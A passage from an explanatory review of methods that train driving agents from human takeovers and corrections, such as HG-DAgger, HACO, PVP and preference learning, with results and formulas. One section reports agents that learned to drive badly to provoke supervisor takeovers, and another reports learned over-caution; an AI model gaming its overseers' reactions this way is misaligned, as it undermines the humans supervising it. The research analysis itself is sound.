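Takeovers become a small part of the data as the agent improves. Suppose that in ten minutes of driving, or 6,000 steps, the supervisor has control for 300. If training weights all steps equally, takeovers make up 5 per cent of the examples, and the agent can achieve a low average error while handling those situations badly. HG-DAgger avoids this imbalance by discarding the agent's own 5,700 steps. But without those steps, retraining may cause the agent to make mistakes in situations it previously handled well.

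Intervention Weighted Regression, a method by Mandlekar and colleagues, keeps both kinds of data. Half of each training batch comes from the human's stretches and half from the agent's. In the ten-minute example, each rescue step therefore counts 19 times as much as an agent step. The agent's steps keep the new policy close to the old one, while the extra weight on the rescues makes the policy learn them.

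The tests used simulated robot arms. In one, the arm had to thread a rod through a ring. An agent trained on 30 demonstrations succeeded 58 per cent of the time. After three rounds of corrections, success rose to 87 per cent with Intervention Weighted Regression and 75 per cent with HG-DAgger. Training on both kinds of data without the extra weight also gave 75 per cent, and a similar amount of ordinary demonstration data gave 77 per cent. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied their weighting to the data collected with HG-DAgger, success also reached 87 per cent, so the improvement came from how training used the corrections.

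The gain may be smaller in driving. Mandlekar and colleagues note that many different actions will keep a car on the road, whereas threading a rod allows almost no error. Squeezing between a van and an oncoming bus also leaves little room for error, but such moments are a small part of most trips.

### Who decides when to correct

Human-gated methods need someone to watch the whole drive, including the long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. In agent-gated methods, the agent requests help, so the supervisor can do something else until then. However, the agent must detect when it is about to go wrong, which is difficult.

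*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several networks for the same task and treats the spread of their outputs as a measure of uncertainty. The spread tends to be larger in unfamiliar situations. The agent may act only if the spread is below one threshold and its action is within another threshold of the expert's. Menda and colleagues tested this rule on a pendulum and a running creature, both simulated. The rule was designed to keep training safe, and it saves the expert little effort because the expert has to supply an action for comparison even when uncertainty is low.

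The agent's doubt carries some information about danger on the road. Kelly and colleagues recorded this doubt at each human takeover and used the values from the last quarter of takeovers to set a threshold. In simulation, the trained agent collided about once every 1,650 metres when it started with doubt below the threshold and about once every 130 metres when it started with doubt above it.

Familiar situations can still be dangerous, however. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore add a learned estimate of the chance that the agent will complete its task. The agent requests help if the situation is unusually novel or that chance is unusually low. The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1 per cent of time steps, and the program chooses thresholds that only the most novel and riskiest 1 per cent of past situations exceed. They define the supervisor's burden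 as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of times control passes to the human, L is the time lost in switching, and I is the average length of an intervention, both in time steps.

Ten people used four methods to supervise three simulated robot arms. With the agent-gated methods, they played a card-matching game between requests, but with HG-DAgger they had to watch all three arms and could not play. ThriftyDAgger needed an average of 7.9 interventions and 179 human actions per session, compared with 10.6 and 198 for HG-DAgger. If each intervention adds ten steps for switching, the total burdens are about 258 and 304 steps. These totals leave out the effort of watching, so they understate the difference. The arms also completed more tasks with ThriftyDAgger (9.2, compared with 5.1 for HG-DAgger).

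SafeDAgger, an older agent-gated method, did worse than HG-DAgger, with 22 interventions and only 3 completed tasks. Letting the agent decide when to ask for help therefore saves effort only if its requests are well chosen. The arms could also wait for help, and with ThriftyDAgger they were idle for an average of 26 time steps. A simulator can pause a car in the same way, but a car on a real motorway cannot stop and wait for a person to respond.

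*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces AIM, which learns from earlier takeovers when to request help. The expert watches the first two drives and intervenes as in HG-DAgger. A second network then learns to give a score of −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to any agent action that differs from them by more than a set amount. Training also passes scores back to earlier steps, so a request can come before the mistake. The agent requests help when its action's score is in the top 5 per cent of scores from its own driving, and takes control back once its action is close enough to the expert's.

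In one MetaDrive example, a car ahead suddenly turned right. The expert wanted to intervene, but the uncertainty estimated by an ensemble stayed below the threshold for requesting help. On a later curve, the estimate triggered a request for help that the agent did not need. Cai and colleagues compared methods under a limit of 2,000 steps of expert time, counting watching and driving equally.

| Method | Who decides | Steps with the expert in control | Total steps | Success rate |
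|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert drives throughout | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | Expert | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

AIM came close to the expert's own success rate of 84 per cent. Its lead over ThriftyDAgger is more convincing than its lead over HG-DAgger, because AIM and ThriftyDAgger had about the same number of expert actions. HG-DAgger had fewer than half as many, since watching used up the rest of its budget. If watching is less tiring than driving, the table's comparison is unfair to the human-gated methods. The paper also reports that Ensemble-DAgger finished 60 per cent of its routes but had an average route completion of 54 per cent. One of these figures must be wrong, because the finished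 routes alone would bring the average to at least 60 per cent.

No people took part in the experiment. The expert was a neural network trained for 20 million steps, which is probably easier to copy than a person. A clone of this network trained on 2,000 steps of data reached the destination a third of the time, while the clone of a human driver described earlier never did after 20,000, though the two tests may have differed in other ways. The experiment also leaves out one of the main problems with interrupting a person, who needs time to look up and understand the scene.

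### Predicting the takeover and the human's action

An agent can also learn to supply the correction itself. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, a different team from the one behind CLEAR, do this in CARLA. People watch an existing agent and correct its errors from a keyboard. A small network then trains on the camera images, the car's motion and the corrections. It learns to predict both the human's action and P, the probability that a takeover is needed. The car executes a blend:

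action = P × predicted human action + (1 − P) × original agent's action.

In one recorded example, the agent steered at −0.16 and the human at −0.34. With P at 0.5, the car would steer at −0.25. Blending smooths the change of control, but it can fail when the agent and the human choose different safe manoeuvres. If the original agent would pass an obstacle on the left and the human on the right, the car would steer straight at it under an even blend.

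P only partly reflects human judgement. Its training label comes from a formula that combines distance to obstacles, deviation from the planned path and the mismatch between predicted and actual situations. The network therefore learns when a takeover is due under that formula, which may differ from when a person would want one.

When Shi and colleagues added their network to LMDrive, an agent built on a language model, its driving score on the long routes rose from 27.0 to 35.6 and its route completion from 47 to 55 per cent. Its score for avoiding violations, where higher is better, fell from 0.72 to 0.65. That score also fell on the long routes for the two other agents they tested, although it rose on shorter ones. An agent that gets further has more chances to commit a violation, which may explain some of the fall, but the claim that corrections reduced violations does not hold for long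 routes.

The amount of correction mattered more than the supervisor's skill. Corrections from inexperienced drivers gave a long-route score of 34.5, compared with 35.6 from experienced ones. With at most 1,500 frames of human intervention, the score was 26.5, slightly worse than with no corrections at all. Shi and colleagues suggest that the network had too few examples to predict takeovers properly. When they trained once on a fixed data set instead of repeating DAgger's loop, the score fell to 12.7, less than half that of the unmodified agent. Predicting poorly when to intervene can therefore be worse than leaving the original agent unchanged.

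### Learning the rescue without learning to avoid it

Suppose an agent approaches a queue of stopped cars too fast, and the supervisor takes over and brakes hard. An agent that copies the takeover learns to brake hard when it is close to a queue at high speed. It has no example of slowing down earlier, so the next drive may end in the same emergency stop. HG-DAgger discards the agent's drive up to the queue. Intervention Weighted Regression keeps it and trains the agent to repeat it, partly so that the agent will reach the situations where it has learned to recover.

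The original DAgger suffers less from this, because the expert labels every situation, including the approach, and would have braked sooner. But its training still only reduces the difference between the learner's action and the expert's. It has no term for the takeover, and an error that leads to an emergency counts no more than one of the same size on an empty road.

ThriftyDAgger predicts failure, AIM predicts disagreement with the expert, and the CARLA system predicts takeovers. They use these predictions to request help or blend actions, but they still learn to drive by imitation. Other methods also train the agent on the fact that a human intervened. PVP and HACO learn a value function from takeovers, and TakeAD adds preference pairs to DAgger. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, PVP matched HG-DAgger's success rate with fewer than half as many steps of expert driving.

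## Learning a value function from takeovers

Methods that copy corrections learn only from what the human did during a takeover. To learn from the action the human rejected as well, researchers train a value function, which estimates how good an action is in a given situation, including its later consequences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this estimate adds up the rewards the agent can expect. If the value function is learned from takeovers instead, nobody has to write a reward function.

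### How HACO works

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, introduced a method of this kind called HACO. A person sits at a steering wheel while the agent drives, and presses a paddle to take over. During a takeover, the program records both the human's action and the action the agent would have taken. It also keeps the agent's own driving. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average of

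Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a),

where s is the situation and a is the agent's action in it. Q is a value that reflects the human's choices, H(π) is a bonus for variety in the agent's actions, and Q_int is the total penalty the agent can expect for causing takeovers.

Training raises the value, Q, of the human's action and lowers that of the agent's action wherever the human took over. It also pulls the value of every recorded action towards 0.99 times the value of the action the agent would take next, so later values influence earlier ones. If an action leads to one with a value of 1 after 20 steps, its value approaches 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, leaving aside the variety bonus. The agent can therefore prefer one action to another even in situations where nobody intervened.

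The variety bonus, a standard tool called entropy regularisation, makes the agent try different actions. This causes many crashes in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in HACO the human supervisor interrupts dangerous attempts, so the agent explores mainly what the supervisor tolerates. With too little variety, the agent would seldom reach the situations the supervisor prefers, and their high values could not spread to earlier steps.

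The penalty for a takeover is

C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖),

where a_n is the agent's action and a_h the human's. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two actions. If each action is an arrow, with steering on one axis and the pedals on the other, the cosine depends only on the angle between the arrows. The penalty is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

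Suppose the agent steers left at half throttle, (0.5, 0.5), and the human steers right at half throttle, (−0.5, 0.5). The products are −0.25 and 0.25, which cancel, so the penalty is 1. If the agent applies full throttle, (0, 1), and the human takes over and applies a tenth of it, (0, 0.1), the arrows point the same way. The penalty is therefore 0, even though the full throttle may be what alarmed the human. The penalty is also 0 if the agent brakes gently where the human brakes as hard as possible. But if the agent steers one hundredth to the left and the human one hundredth to the right, the penalty is 2, although nobody in the car would notice the difference. Q partly compensates for this weakness, because it still ranks the human's light throttle above the agent's full throttle.

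HACO applies the penalty only at the first step of a takeover. Because people react late, the agent may already be steering away from danger when the human takes over. The agent's action is then similar to the human's, so the penalty is small, whereas a fixed penalty would punish the agent for a correct action.

With Q_int, the agent can learn to avoid an emergency as well as escape from it. Suppose the agent approaches a queue of stopped cars too fast. If it is at full throttle when the human brakes, the penalty is 2. Three seconds (30 steps) earlier, the expected penalty for continuing the same way is 2 × 0.99³⁰, or about 1.5. Slowing down then would prevent the takeover and incur no penalty, so training favours it.

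### Fifty minutes of supervision

Li and colleagues trained HACO on 50 MetaDrive maps with traffic, cones and warning triangles, and tested it without a supervisor on 50 others. Training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the human drove for about 8,300 of them. The agent reached its destination on 83 per cent of test drives. The closest reinforcement learner, which trained on MetaDrive's reward with a deduction for crashes, reached 82 per cent after a million steps.

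HACO had about 30 safety violations (collisions with vehicles or obstacles) during training, while the reinforcement learner had about 2,760. Most of this 92-fold difference comes from the amount of driving, since HACO had 1.0 violations per 1,000 steps and the reinforcement learner had 2.8. HACO's main achievement is therefore that it needed about a thirtieth of the driving.

After training, HACO's agent was no safer than the reinforcement learner's. It averaged 0.79 violations per test drive, compared with 0.73 for the reinforcement learner's agent and 0.16 for the human. A drive counts as a success in this test if the car arrives, even after a collision, so the 83 per cent success rate includes any such drives.

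In CARLA, HACO's agent trained for 8,000 steps in one town and succeeded on 35 per cent of drives in another. A reinforcement learner needed 500,000 steps to reach the same rate.

During training, safety depends on the supervisor. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, a paper that shares all three of HACO's authors, prove a simple limit for this kind of shared driving. The expected number of undesired actions, with later ones discounted, is at most

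(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ).

Here κ is the chance per step that the agent does something undesired and the human lets it pass, ε is the chance that the human's own action is undesired, ψ is the takeover rate, and γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.002, ε = 0.001, ψ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.23, of which 0.20 comes from undesired actions that the human lets pass. In this example, the human's attention matters far more than their driving skill. The limit does not cover the agent's behaviour after the human stops supervising.

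The human evidence for HACO is limited. Each experiment had one human subject, and Li and colleagues ran the main experiment three times and the tests of rival human-supervised methods only once. *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) tested a related method with 40 people. However, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), at another laboratory, have since run HACO with their own supervisor, a driver with seven years' experience, and also reached 83 per cent, as reported in *HAIM-DRL*.

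### Agents that exploit the supervisor

Li and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of HACO to see what each contributed. Without the takeover penalty, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road. This made the human take over in training, but there was no human in testing, and the agent never reached a destination.

The reason is that Q estimates how well things go when a human is ready to step in, rather than how well the agent drives alone. When the agent steers towards the edge, the human takes over. The human's actions have high values, which spread back to the steps that led to the takeover. Training can then favour actions that lead to danger, even though it ranks the agent's last action before the takeover below the human's.

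Peng and colleagues ran into the same problem in a pilot experiment with a simpler design. They gave a reward of +1 for every step in which the human was in control, to teach the agent that the human's actions were good. The agent instead learned to misbehave constantly so that the human would stay in control, and it learned nothing useful however much the human intervened. They could not give a matching reward of −1 for the agent's rejected actions, because the usual update requires the situation that follows an action, and the simulator never carried out the rejected ones.

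These results matter for alignment because a human was present throughout and gave correct demonstrations. Neither agent needed a concept of a supervisor. The training signal depended on the human's behaviour, which the agent could change by driving badly. The car that stopped on the slip road exploited a gap in a written reward. Learning from a person's reactions avoids that gap but lets the agent gain by provoking those reactions.

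Li and colleagues saw the opposite failure with a cruder penalty, a flat 1 for each takeover regardless of what the agent and the human did. In testing, the agent never left its starting point. They attribute this to badly timed takeovers, which penalised correct actions. An agent that cannot tell which ways of driving lead to a penalty may treat standing still as the best choice.

Success also fell from 83 to 40 per cent when the human took over less often and drove for longer each time. Li and colleagues ran some of these variants only once, so the results show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

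Penalising takeovers also makes the takeover rate less useful as a measure of alignment. HACO's takeover rate fell during training, but the agent was trained directly to lower it. An agent can lower the rate by driving better or by making mistakes that the supervisor tends to miss. Tests without a supervisor, which count crashes and arrivals separately, are a better check.

### Over-caution learned from rescues

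An agent can learn preferences that nobody stated. In one MetaDrive scene, HACO's agent could pass a car on either side and chose the right. Its value function assigned a much higher value to the path on the right, and Li and colleagues say this resembles the human's preference.

The agent also learned to drive too cautiously. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it drives more slowly and gives way more often at junctions than agents trained by reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the human usually rescuing the car by slowing it down. Each rescue trains the agent to value braking above what it was doing. The agent cannot directly tell whether the human braked because slow driving is generally better or because the car was already in trouble.

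This caution did not measurably improve safety, since the two agents had similar numbers of violations on test drives. HACO's agent scored 349 points per drive on MetaDrive's reward, which increases with progress and speed, compared with 387 for the reinforcement learner. The human's recorded drives scored 358, so some of the slowness may come from how that person drove.

Sudden braking also affects the cars behind. Huang and colleagues keep HACO's takeover penalty and add a cost for disturbing the following traffic. A standard model of human driving predicts how the average speed of those cars will change. The disturbance rate, which counts actions whose acceleration exceeds a set limit, fell from 0.038 with HACO to 0.0023 with their method, while the success rate stayed about the same.

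It is unclear how the added cost achieved this. The published formula is

cost = 1 − exp(−Δv),

where Δv is the predicted change in the average speed of the cars behind. If they slow down by 1 metre per second, the cost is −1.7, which amounts to a bonus for holding them up. Either the printed formula has the wrong sign for braking, or the improvement came mainly from penalising harsh acceleration.

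### Proxy Value Propagation

Peng and colleagues' own method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), is simpler than HACO. It sets a target value of +1 for the human's action during a takeover and −1 for the agent's. In those situations, training minimises

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

As in HACO, training also spreads values to earlier steps without using any reward. Three other things change:

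- **Limits on the values.** HACO pushes the values of the two actions apart without setting a target for either. When Peng and colleagues put a similar rule without limits into PVP, success in CARLA fell from 73 to 27 per cent. Extreme human actions gained ever higher values, and the agent quickly learned to copy them.
- **No random actions.** PVP's agent always takes the action it rates highest. Supervisors had found random steering tiring to watch and hard to correct, and a version of PVP with random actions succeeded on only 20 per cent of the CARLA drives.
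- **Equal shares of data.** Like Intervention Weighted Regression, PVP draws half of each training batch from takeovers. Otherwise the agent can forget brief but essential lessons, such as how to pull away at the start of a drive.

PVP has no separate penalty for takeovers, so it is less clear how it teaches an agent to avoid trouble. Its update passes back the value of the best action available in the next situation. If a fast approach to a queue ends in a takeover, the best action there is the human's braking, with a value of about +1. The step before therefore gets about 0.99, and the update does not pass back the −1. Some of the −1 may still reach earlier moments, because a neural network tends to give similar values to similar situations. Peng and colleagues don't report that PVP's agents exploited their supervisors. The limits on the values may help prevent this, but Peng and colleagues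 did not test the limits' effect separately.

In MetaDrive, with keyboard control, PVP reached 86 per cent success after 40,000 steps, of which the human drove 14,600. When Peng and colleagues stopped values from spreading to earlier steps, success fell to 22 per cent. PVP's advantage therefore depends on learning from whole stretches of driving, not just the moments when the human was in control. Five students supervised the agents and rated the methods from 1 to 5. PVP averaged 4.8 for following their intentions and 4.7 for freedom from stress, while HACO averaged 3.0 and 2.3.

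A different team, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), built on PVP in *From Learning to Mastery*. Their method, H-DSAC, uses the same labels but predicts a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number. Its success rate was 83 per cent, against 80 for PVP, a difference well within the variation between runs. Collisions fell more substantially, from 0.65 to 0.31 per test drive. The team also trained a real vehicle on a university campus. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses a learned value function to decide when to override a physical robot.

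The four teams tested several of the same methods in MetaDrive, and their success rates differ widely.

| Study | Control device | HG-DAgger | Intervention Weighted Regression | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (HACO) | Wheel | 4% | 64% | 83% | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Wheel | 4% | 61% | 83% | – |
| Peng and colleagues | Keyboard | 5% | 47% | 14% | 86% |
| Li and colleagues (H-DSAC) | Wheel | 30% | 70% | – | 80% |

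HACO fell from 83 per cent to 14 per cent when a keyboard replaced the wheel, despite 10,000 more training steps. Gradual steering is difficult with a keyboard, which may matter because HACO's penalty depends on the angle between two actions. However, the supervisors and other details changed too.

HG-DAgger's results also vary widely. It did badly in all four of these studies but reached 61 per cent, almost as high as PVP, when a trained network supervised. PVP therefore has a large advantage over copying in the tests with people, but the size of that advantage depends on who supervises and how the researchers set up each method. Peng and colleagues also report results for the best version of each agent during training, which tends to inflate the results of all the methods they compare.

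### Adding an imperfect reward

PVP needs a person to watch the entire training run. A rough reward, such as a penalty for crashing, takes almost no effort to write and could supply some of the missing information. However, adding MetaDrive's own reward to PVP lowered success from 86 to 76 per cent in MetaDrive and from 73 to 47 per cent in CARLA. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want.

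*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces ICoPro, a method that combines these two sources differently. The agent drives without takeovers, and a person then reviews short recorded segments and may choose a better action for one moment in each. People label at most 1 per cent of the steps.

ICoPro first trains the value function on the corrections alone. For each corrected moment it minimises

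max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_h),

where m(a) is 0 for the human's action and 0.05 for every other. Suppose the agent values "faster" at 0.80 and "slower" at 0.78, and the human chose "slower". The error is 0.80 + 0.05 − 0.78 = 0.07. It reaches zero once "slower" is at least 0.05 ahead of every other action. Training then continues with the reward and the corrections together. For moments without a correction, ICoPro uses the agent's own current choices as provisional labels, so that its behaviour does not shift too abruptly.

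This rule requires only that the human's action be valued above the alternatives by a small margin, so the reward can determine the overall scale. PVP instead ties the human's action to a fixed value, which Jiang and colleagues think is why their adapted version of it did worse in the same tests. That version received a few corrections to recordings instead of a supervisor's continuous takeovers, so the result is limited evidence about PVP used as its designers intended.

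The driving test was a straight motorway with 40 other cars and five possible actions: change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. A trained program supplied most of the corrections. With 1,500 corrections, ICoPro drove almost as well as the program under several faulty rewards. An agent that learned only from those rewards often ended up driving poorly. ICoPro also still performed well when random actions replaced up to a quarter of the corrections. A simpler method that also combined corrections with rewards did about as well on the motorway, and ICoPro's extra features helped mainly in harder video games.

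Jiang and colleagues also ran a small test with 500 corrections from people. The instructions were to drive as fast as possible, overtake and avoid crashing, but the reward only penalised crashes. The agent learned to overtake and averaged 29 metres per second, close to the maximum of 30. An agent trained on this reward alone never learned to drive this way.

But the agent crashed on 22 per cent of its drives, none of which lasted longer than 50 seconds. An agent that only copied the same corrections crashed on 41 per cent, so the reward seems to have made the driving safer. HACO's rescues made its agent too cautious, but here the corrections came from people who had been told to go fast, and the agent learned to drive recklessly.

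The interactive double deep Q-network, or iDDQN, uses human actions to adjust an ordinary reward-based value function. Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Double Deep Q-network*, tested it in AirSim, a simulator with realistic camera images. The agent drove at 32 to 40 km/h and could only steer, not brake. The human steered at scheduled intervals rather than in response to danger, so an intervention did not mean the agent had made a mistake.

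When the human steers, iDDQN combines the values of both actions,

Q_combined = λ Q(s, a_h) + (1 − λ) Q(s, a_n),

and moves the result towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next situation. The weight λ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over 80,000 steps, so the human's influence fades.

Oddly, the formula gives the agent's action part of the credit, even though only the human's action affected the car. With λ at 0.5, both actions receive equal credit for what the human achieved, and as λ approaches 0, nearly all of it goes to the agent's action. HACO and PVP instead lower the value of the rejected action. Sharing credit in this way may help explain why a constant λ of 0.5 scored worse in training than using no human input (695 points against 762). Sygkounas and colleagues attribute the low score to conflicts between the human's and the agent's choices.

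The version with a falling λ did best, with 859 points in the training environment and 235 on an unfamiliar coastal road. Without human input, the agent scored only 78 on the coastal road. However, each drive ended either in success at 1,000 points or in a collision, so an average of 235 means that at least about three-quarters of the coastal drives ended in a collision. Sygkounas and colleagues also ran the experiments with human input just two times.

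They added a check on whether each intervention was useful. One network predicts what the next camera image and reward would have been if the agent had kept control, and another predicts whether the car would have crashed. The program then compares the predicted reward over four steps with the reward the human earned. In one example, the human earned 2.22 and the agent would have earned an estimated 2.04. The check agreed with the human's intervention 94 per cent of the time. Four steps may be too few to show the benefit of an early correction. The check also relies on the written reward, which covers only position on the road, smooth steering and crashes, so it may classify a correction as useless if the correction addresses something the reward leaves out.

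## Turning takeovers into preference pairs

HACO and PVP use the action a supervisor rejects to train a value function. A preference pair is simpler and records only that one action or path is better than another in the same situation. Training then makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Every takeover contains such a pair, since the supervisor's action replaces the one the agent was about to take.

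### Labelling situations the car never reached

Cai and colleagues built their display of the car's predicted path for a method called Predictive Preference Learning (PPL). The display shows where the car would go if the agent repeated its current action for ten steps, or one second. A person who expects the path to end badly takes over for that second.

Seeing a second ahead lets people intervene while the car is still safe, but it leaves a gap in the data. If a person takes over 15 metres from a parked van, the recording shows how to steer at 15 metres but not at 11, where the agent may well end up when it drives alone.

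At each step of a takeover, PPL computes the action the agent would have taken and predicts the situations it would lead to over the next L steps, where L is the preference horizon. It then marks the human's action as better than the agent's in the current situation and in each of the L predicted ones. With L set to 4, each step of human driving produces five preference pairs, so a one-second takeover of 10 steps produces 50.

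HACO and PVP pass information from a takeover back to the steps before it, while PPL carries it forward to the places the agent was heading for. PPL's training also doesn't add up later consequences, so its agent has nothing to gain by provoking a takeover. HACO's agent did provoke takeovers when it was trained without a penalty for them.

### The contrastive loss

For each pair, training minimises

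−log σ(β [log π(a_h | s) − log π(a_n | s)]),

where s is the actual or predicted situation, a_h is the human's action, a_n is the agent's, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). π(a | s) is the probability the agent gives to an action (strictly a density, since steering and pedals vary continuously). Cai and colleagues set the weight β to 0.1.

The expression in square brackets is the gap between the two log-probabilities. At a gap of −1, the agent's own action is about 2.7 times as probable as the human's, and the loss is −log σ(−0.1), or about 0.744. At a gap of +1, the human's action is about 2.7 times as probable as the agent's, and the loss is about 0.644. Reversing the agent's preference therefore lowers the loss by only 0.1.

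The small weight also means that training hardly slows down once the order is right. The push towards a wider gap is still nine-tenths as strong at +1 as at −1, whereas with a β of 1 it would be little more than a third as strong.

This loss depends only on how probable the human's action is relative to the agent's, so it falls just as much when the agent's action becomes less probable as when the human's becomes more probable. The loss could fall even if both actions became rare, as long as the agent's did so faster. PPL therefore adds an ordinary behaviour cloning loss, −log π(a_h | s), for the situations in which the human actually drove.

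### How far ahead the labels hold

PPL records the human's action at the moment of the takeover and assumes that it would also be right further along the predicted path. Suppose the car is moving at 10 metres per second and the person steers slightly left, 15 metres from the van. After 0.4 seconds on the old path, the van is 11 metres away and the same steering may still avoid it. After one second, the van is 5 metres away and slight steering probably isn't enough. Steering slightly left is still better than going straight, but it is no longer what the person would do.

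A longer horizon thus covers more risky situations with less accurate labels. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the agent's expected total reward, J(agent), can fall short of the human's:

J(human) − J(agent) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist).

Here ε is the error left after training, and δ_pref measures how far the recorded pairs differ from those that would arise if the human and the agent each made a new choice in every predicted situation. δ_dist measures how far the labelled situations differ from those the agent meets when driving alone. A longer horizon reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref, so an intermediate horizon is best.

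The horizon L has to be chosen by experiment because the theorem can't be used to find the best value. In its full form, with β at 0.1 and ε at zero, the theorem's limit exceeds the largest shortfall possible under its own assumptions once δ_pref passes about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In MetaDrive, success rose as L increased from 2 to 4, then levelled off and fell. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. Cai and colleagues used a horizon of 6 for a simulated robot arm fitting a ring over a peg.

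The predictions can be fairly crude. The main experiments made them by running the simulator forward, which is impossible on a real road. When Cai and colleagues instead used a simple formula for the car's motion and treated all other traffic as stationary, the success rate was 78 per cent rather than 81. These figures, like those for the variants described below, come from runs in which a trained program stood in for the human supervisor.

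### Twelve minutes of supervision

Five university students with driving licences and video game experience supervised the agents with a gamepad. They practised until they had driven ten successful runs in a row. They were told to intervene only when the predicted path looked unsafe or illegal, or differed from what they wanted. Each method trained for 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes for PPL. The agents then drove alone on new maps.

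| Method | Steps driven by the human | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| Human driving throughout | – | 95% |

PPL's lead over PVP is 30 percentage points, several times the variation between runs. PPL also led when the trained program supervised and applied the same takeover rule to every method. It reached 80 per cent after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 56 per cent after 10,000. The lead therefore doesn't depend on people using the display better with one method than another.

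The experiment measures the speed of learning. PVP reached 86 per cent in its own study after 40,000 steps, so it might catch up with more supervision. The published results for human supervisors also include arrivals but not collisions on the test drives, so they don't show how safely PPL's agent drove.

HACO learned little in 10,000 steps in the PPL experiments, but its 11 per cent does not show that the 83 per cent Li and colleagues reported was wrong, because the two tests differed. Li and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps, three times as long. Their supervisor used a steering wheel and pedals and drove 28 per cent of the time, whereas the students used a gamepad and drove 63 per cent of the time with HACO. The control device may matter a good deal, since HACO had already done poorly with a keyboard. The length of takeovers may matter too, since HACO also did worse in its own study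 when takeovers were rarer and longer, and the PPL experiments worked in blocks of a whole second.

### What each half of the loss contributes

Cai and colleagues removed parts of PPL one at a time, again with the program as supervisor and 10,000 steps of training. The complete method succeeded on 81 per cent of test drives. Without the preference loss, which leaves only copying, success fell to 42 per cent. Without the copying loss it fell to 4 per cent, and the supervisor had to drive for 5,800 steps instead of 1,800. PPL starts with an untrained agent, and telling it that one action is better than another doesn't teach it how to drive. Cai and colleagues say the copying loss keeps the agent from straying too far from the demonstrations.

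The predicted situations need preference pairs rather than more demonstrations. In a further test, the agent simply copied the human's action in those situations, and success was only 36 per cent, no better than copying the real takeovers alone. The human's action is often not quite right in a predicted situation, so copying it teaches small errors. A preference pair requires only that the human's action be better than what the agent was about to do, which stays true for longer. Both actions in the pair carry information, since replacing either one with a random action cut success to between 38 and 45 per cent.

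### Direct preference optimisation

PPL's loss is a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method developed for language models. As Yang and colleagues write it for driving, DPO minimises

−log σ(β [log (π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log (π(l) / π_ref(l))]),

where w is the preferred path and l the rejected one. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the agent from before this stage of training.

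DPO's loss measures progress relative to a reference policy, here the original agent, while PPL's loss does not. Suppose the original agent gave its own path eight times the probability of the human's, and training has reduced that ratio to two. Under PPL's loss, the pair is still wrongly ordered because the agent's path remains more probable. Under DPO's loss, the change counts as a gain because the probability of the human's path relative to the agent's has quadrupled. Measuring from the original agent helps keep a competent agent from changing more than it needs to.

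DPO, however, needs a competent agent to start from. When Cai and colleagues used it in PPL, the success rate was 80 per cent, almost the same as before, but they first had to train a reference policy on 10,000 steps of expert driving. They don't explain why two other variants did much worse. IPO, which trains towards a fixed gap between the two options, reached 35 per cent, and SLiC-HF, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough, reached 32 per cent.

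Driving methods based on DPO differ mainly in where their pairs come from, and takeovers are only one source. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs from automatic safety scores. The preferred path best combines safety with resemblance to the human driver's path. The rejected path is close to the human's but scores badly on safety, such as one that follows the same line half a metre nearer to a parked car. The best and worst paths would be too easy to tell apart, because an agent already avoids driving into a wall. The *DriveDPO* agent scored 90.0 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. But the safety score used to build the pairs is NAVSIM's own test score, so part of the improvement may come from training on the test measure.

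In *VL-DPO* (2026), a vision-language model chooses the better path in each pair. Training on these pairs alone improved the agent's score on human ratings but moved its paths further from the recorded ones. Imitating the path that people rated highest did better on both measures, and combining imitation with preference training produced the best agent. Unlike in PPL, training on preferences alone helped somewhat, probably because the agent could already drive.

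### TakeAD: imitate first, then compare

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses preference pairs to train an agent that drives from six cameras in CARLA. At each moment, the agent assigns a probability to each of 4,096 standard paths. A separate branch of the network does the same for a few levels of throttle, braking and steering. The car averages the steering and throttle from the two branches and brakes if either branch outputs braking. Because the agent chooses from fixed lists, it has a probability for each option, which a preference loss requires.

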